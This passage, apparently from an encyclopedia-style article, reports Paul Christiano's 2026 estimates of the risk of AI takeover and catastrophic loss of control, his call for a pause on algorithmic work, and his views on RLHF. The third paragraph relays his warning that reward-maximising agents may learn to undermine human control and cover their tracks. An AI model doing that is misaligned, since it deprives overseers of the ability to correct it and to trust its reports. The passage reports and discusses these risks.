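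By 2026 Christiano was far more worried about the speed of AI progress. In his September statement, he estimated a 4% risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI within a year, and 15% within three. In a November interview (Patel 2026, *We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government*), he said the risk for the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and put the chance of superintelligence within a year at roughly one in three if developers did not slow down. He wanted laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research from theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin 2026) quotes him as saying of this work, "I think they should stop that right now".

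This is more a change in urgency than in outlook. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano might have described much the same dangers in 2016, apart from the timing. Calling for a pause also doesn't contradict his defence of RLHF, since he told Patel in 2023 that slower AI development would be good but that making AI less reliable was a poor way to achieve it.

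In the September statement, Christiano warns that agents trained to get as much reward as possible may learn to undermine human control and cover their tracks, and says that recent incidents suggest this is no longer only theoretical. In 2023 he had given the chance to study such failures as a reason for building RLHF early. He does not discuss in the statement whether that early work was worthwhile, and the nine chapter titles of the November interview are all about present and future risks. According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano now thinks that better graders and fixes for exploited rewards will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.
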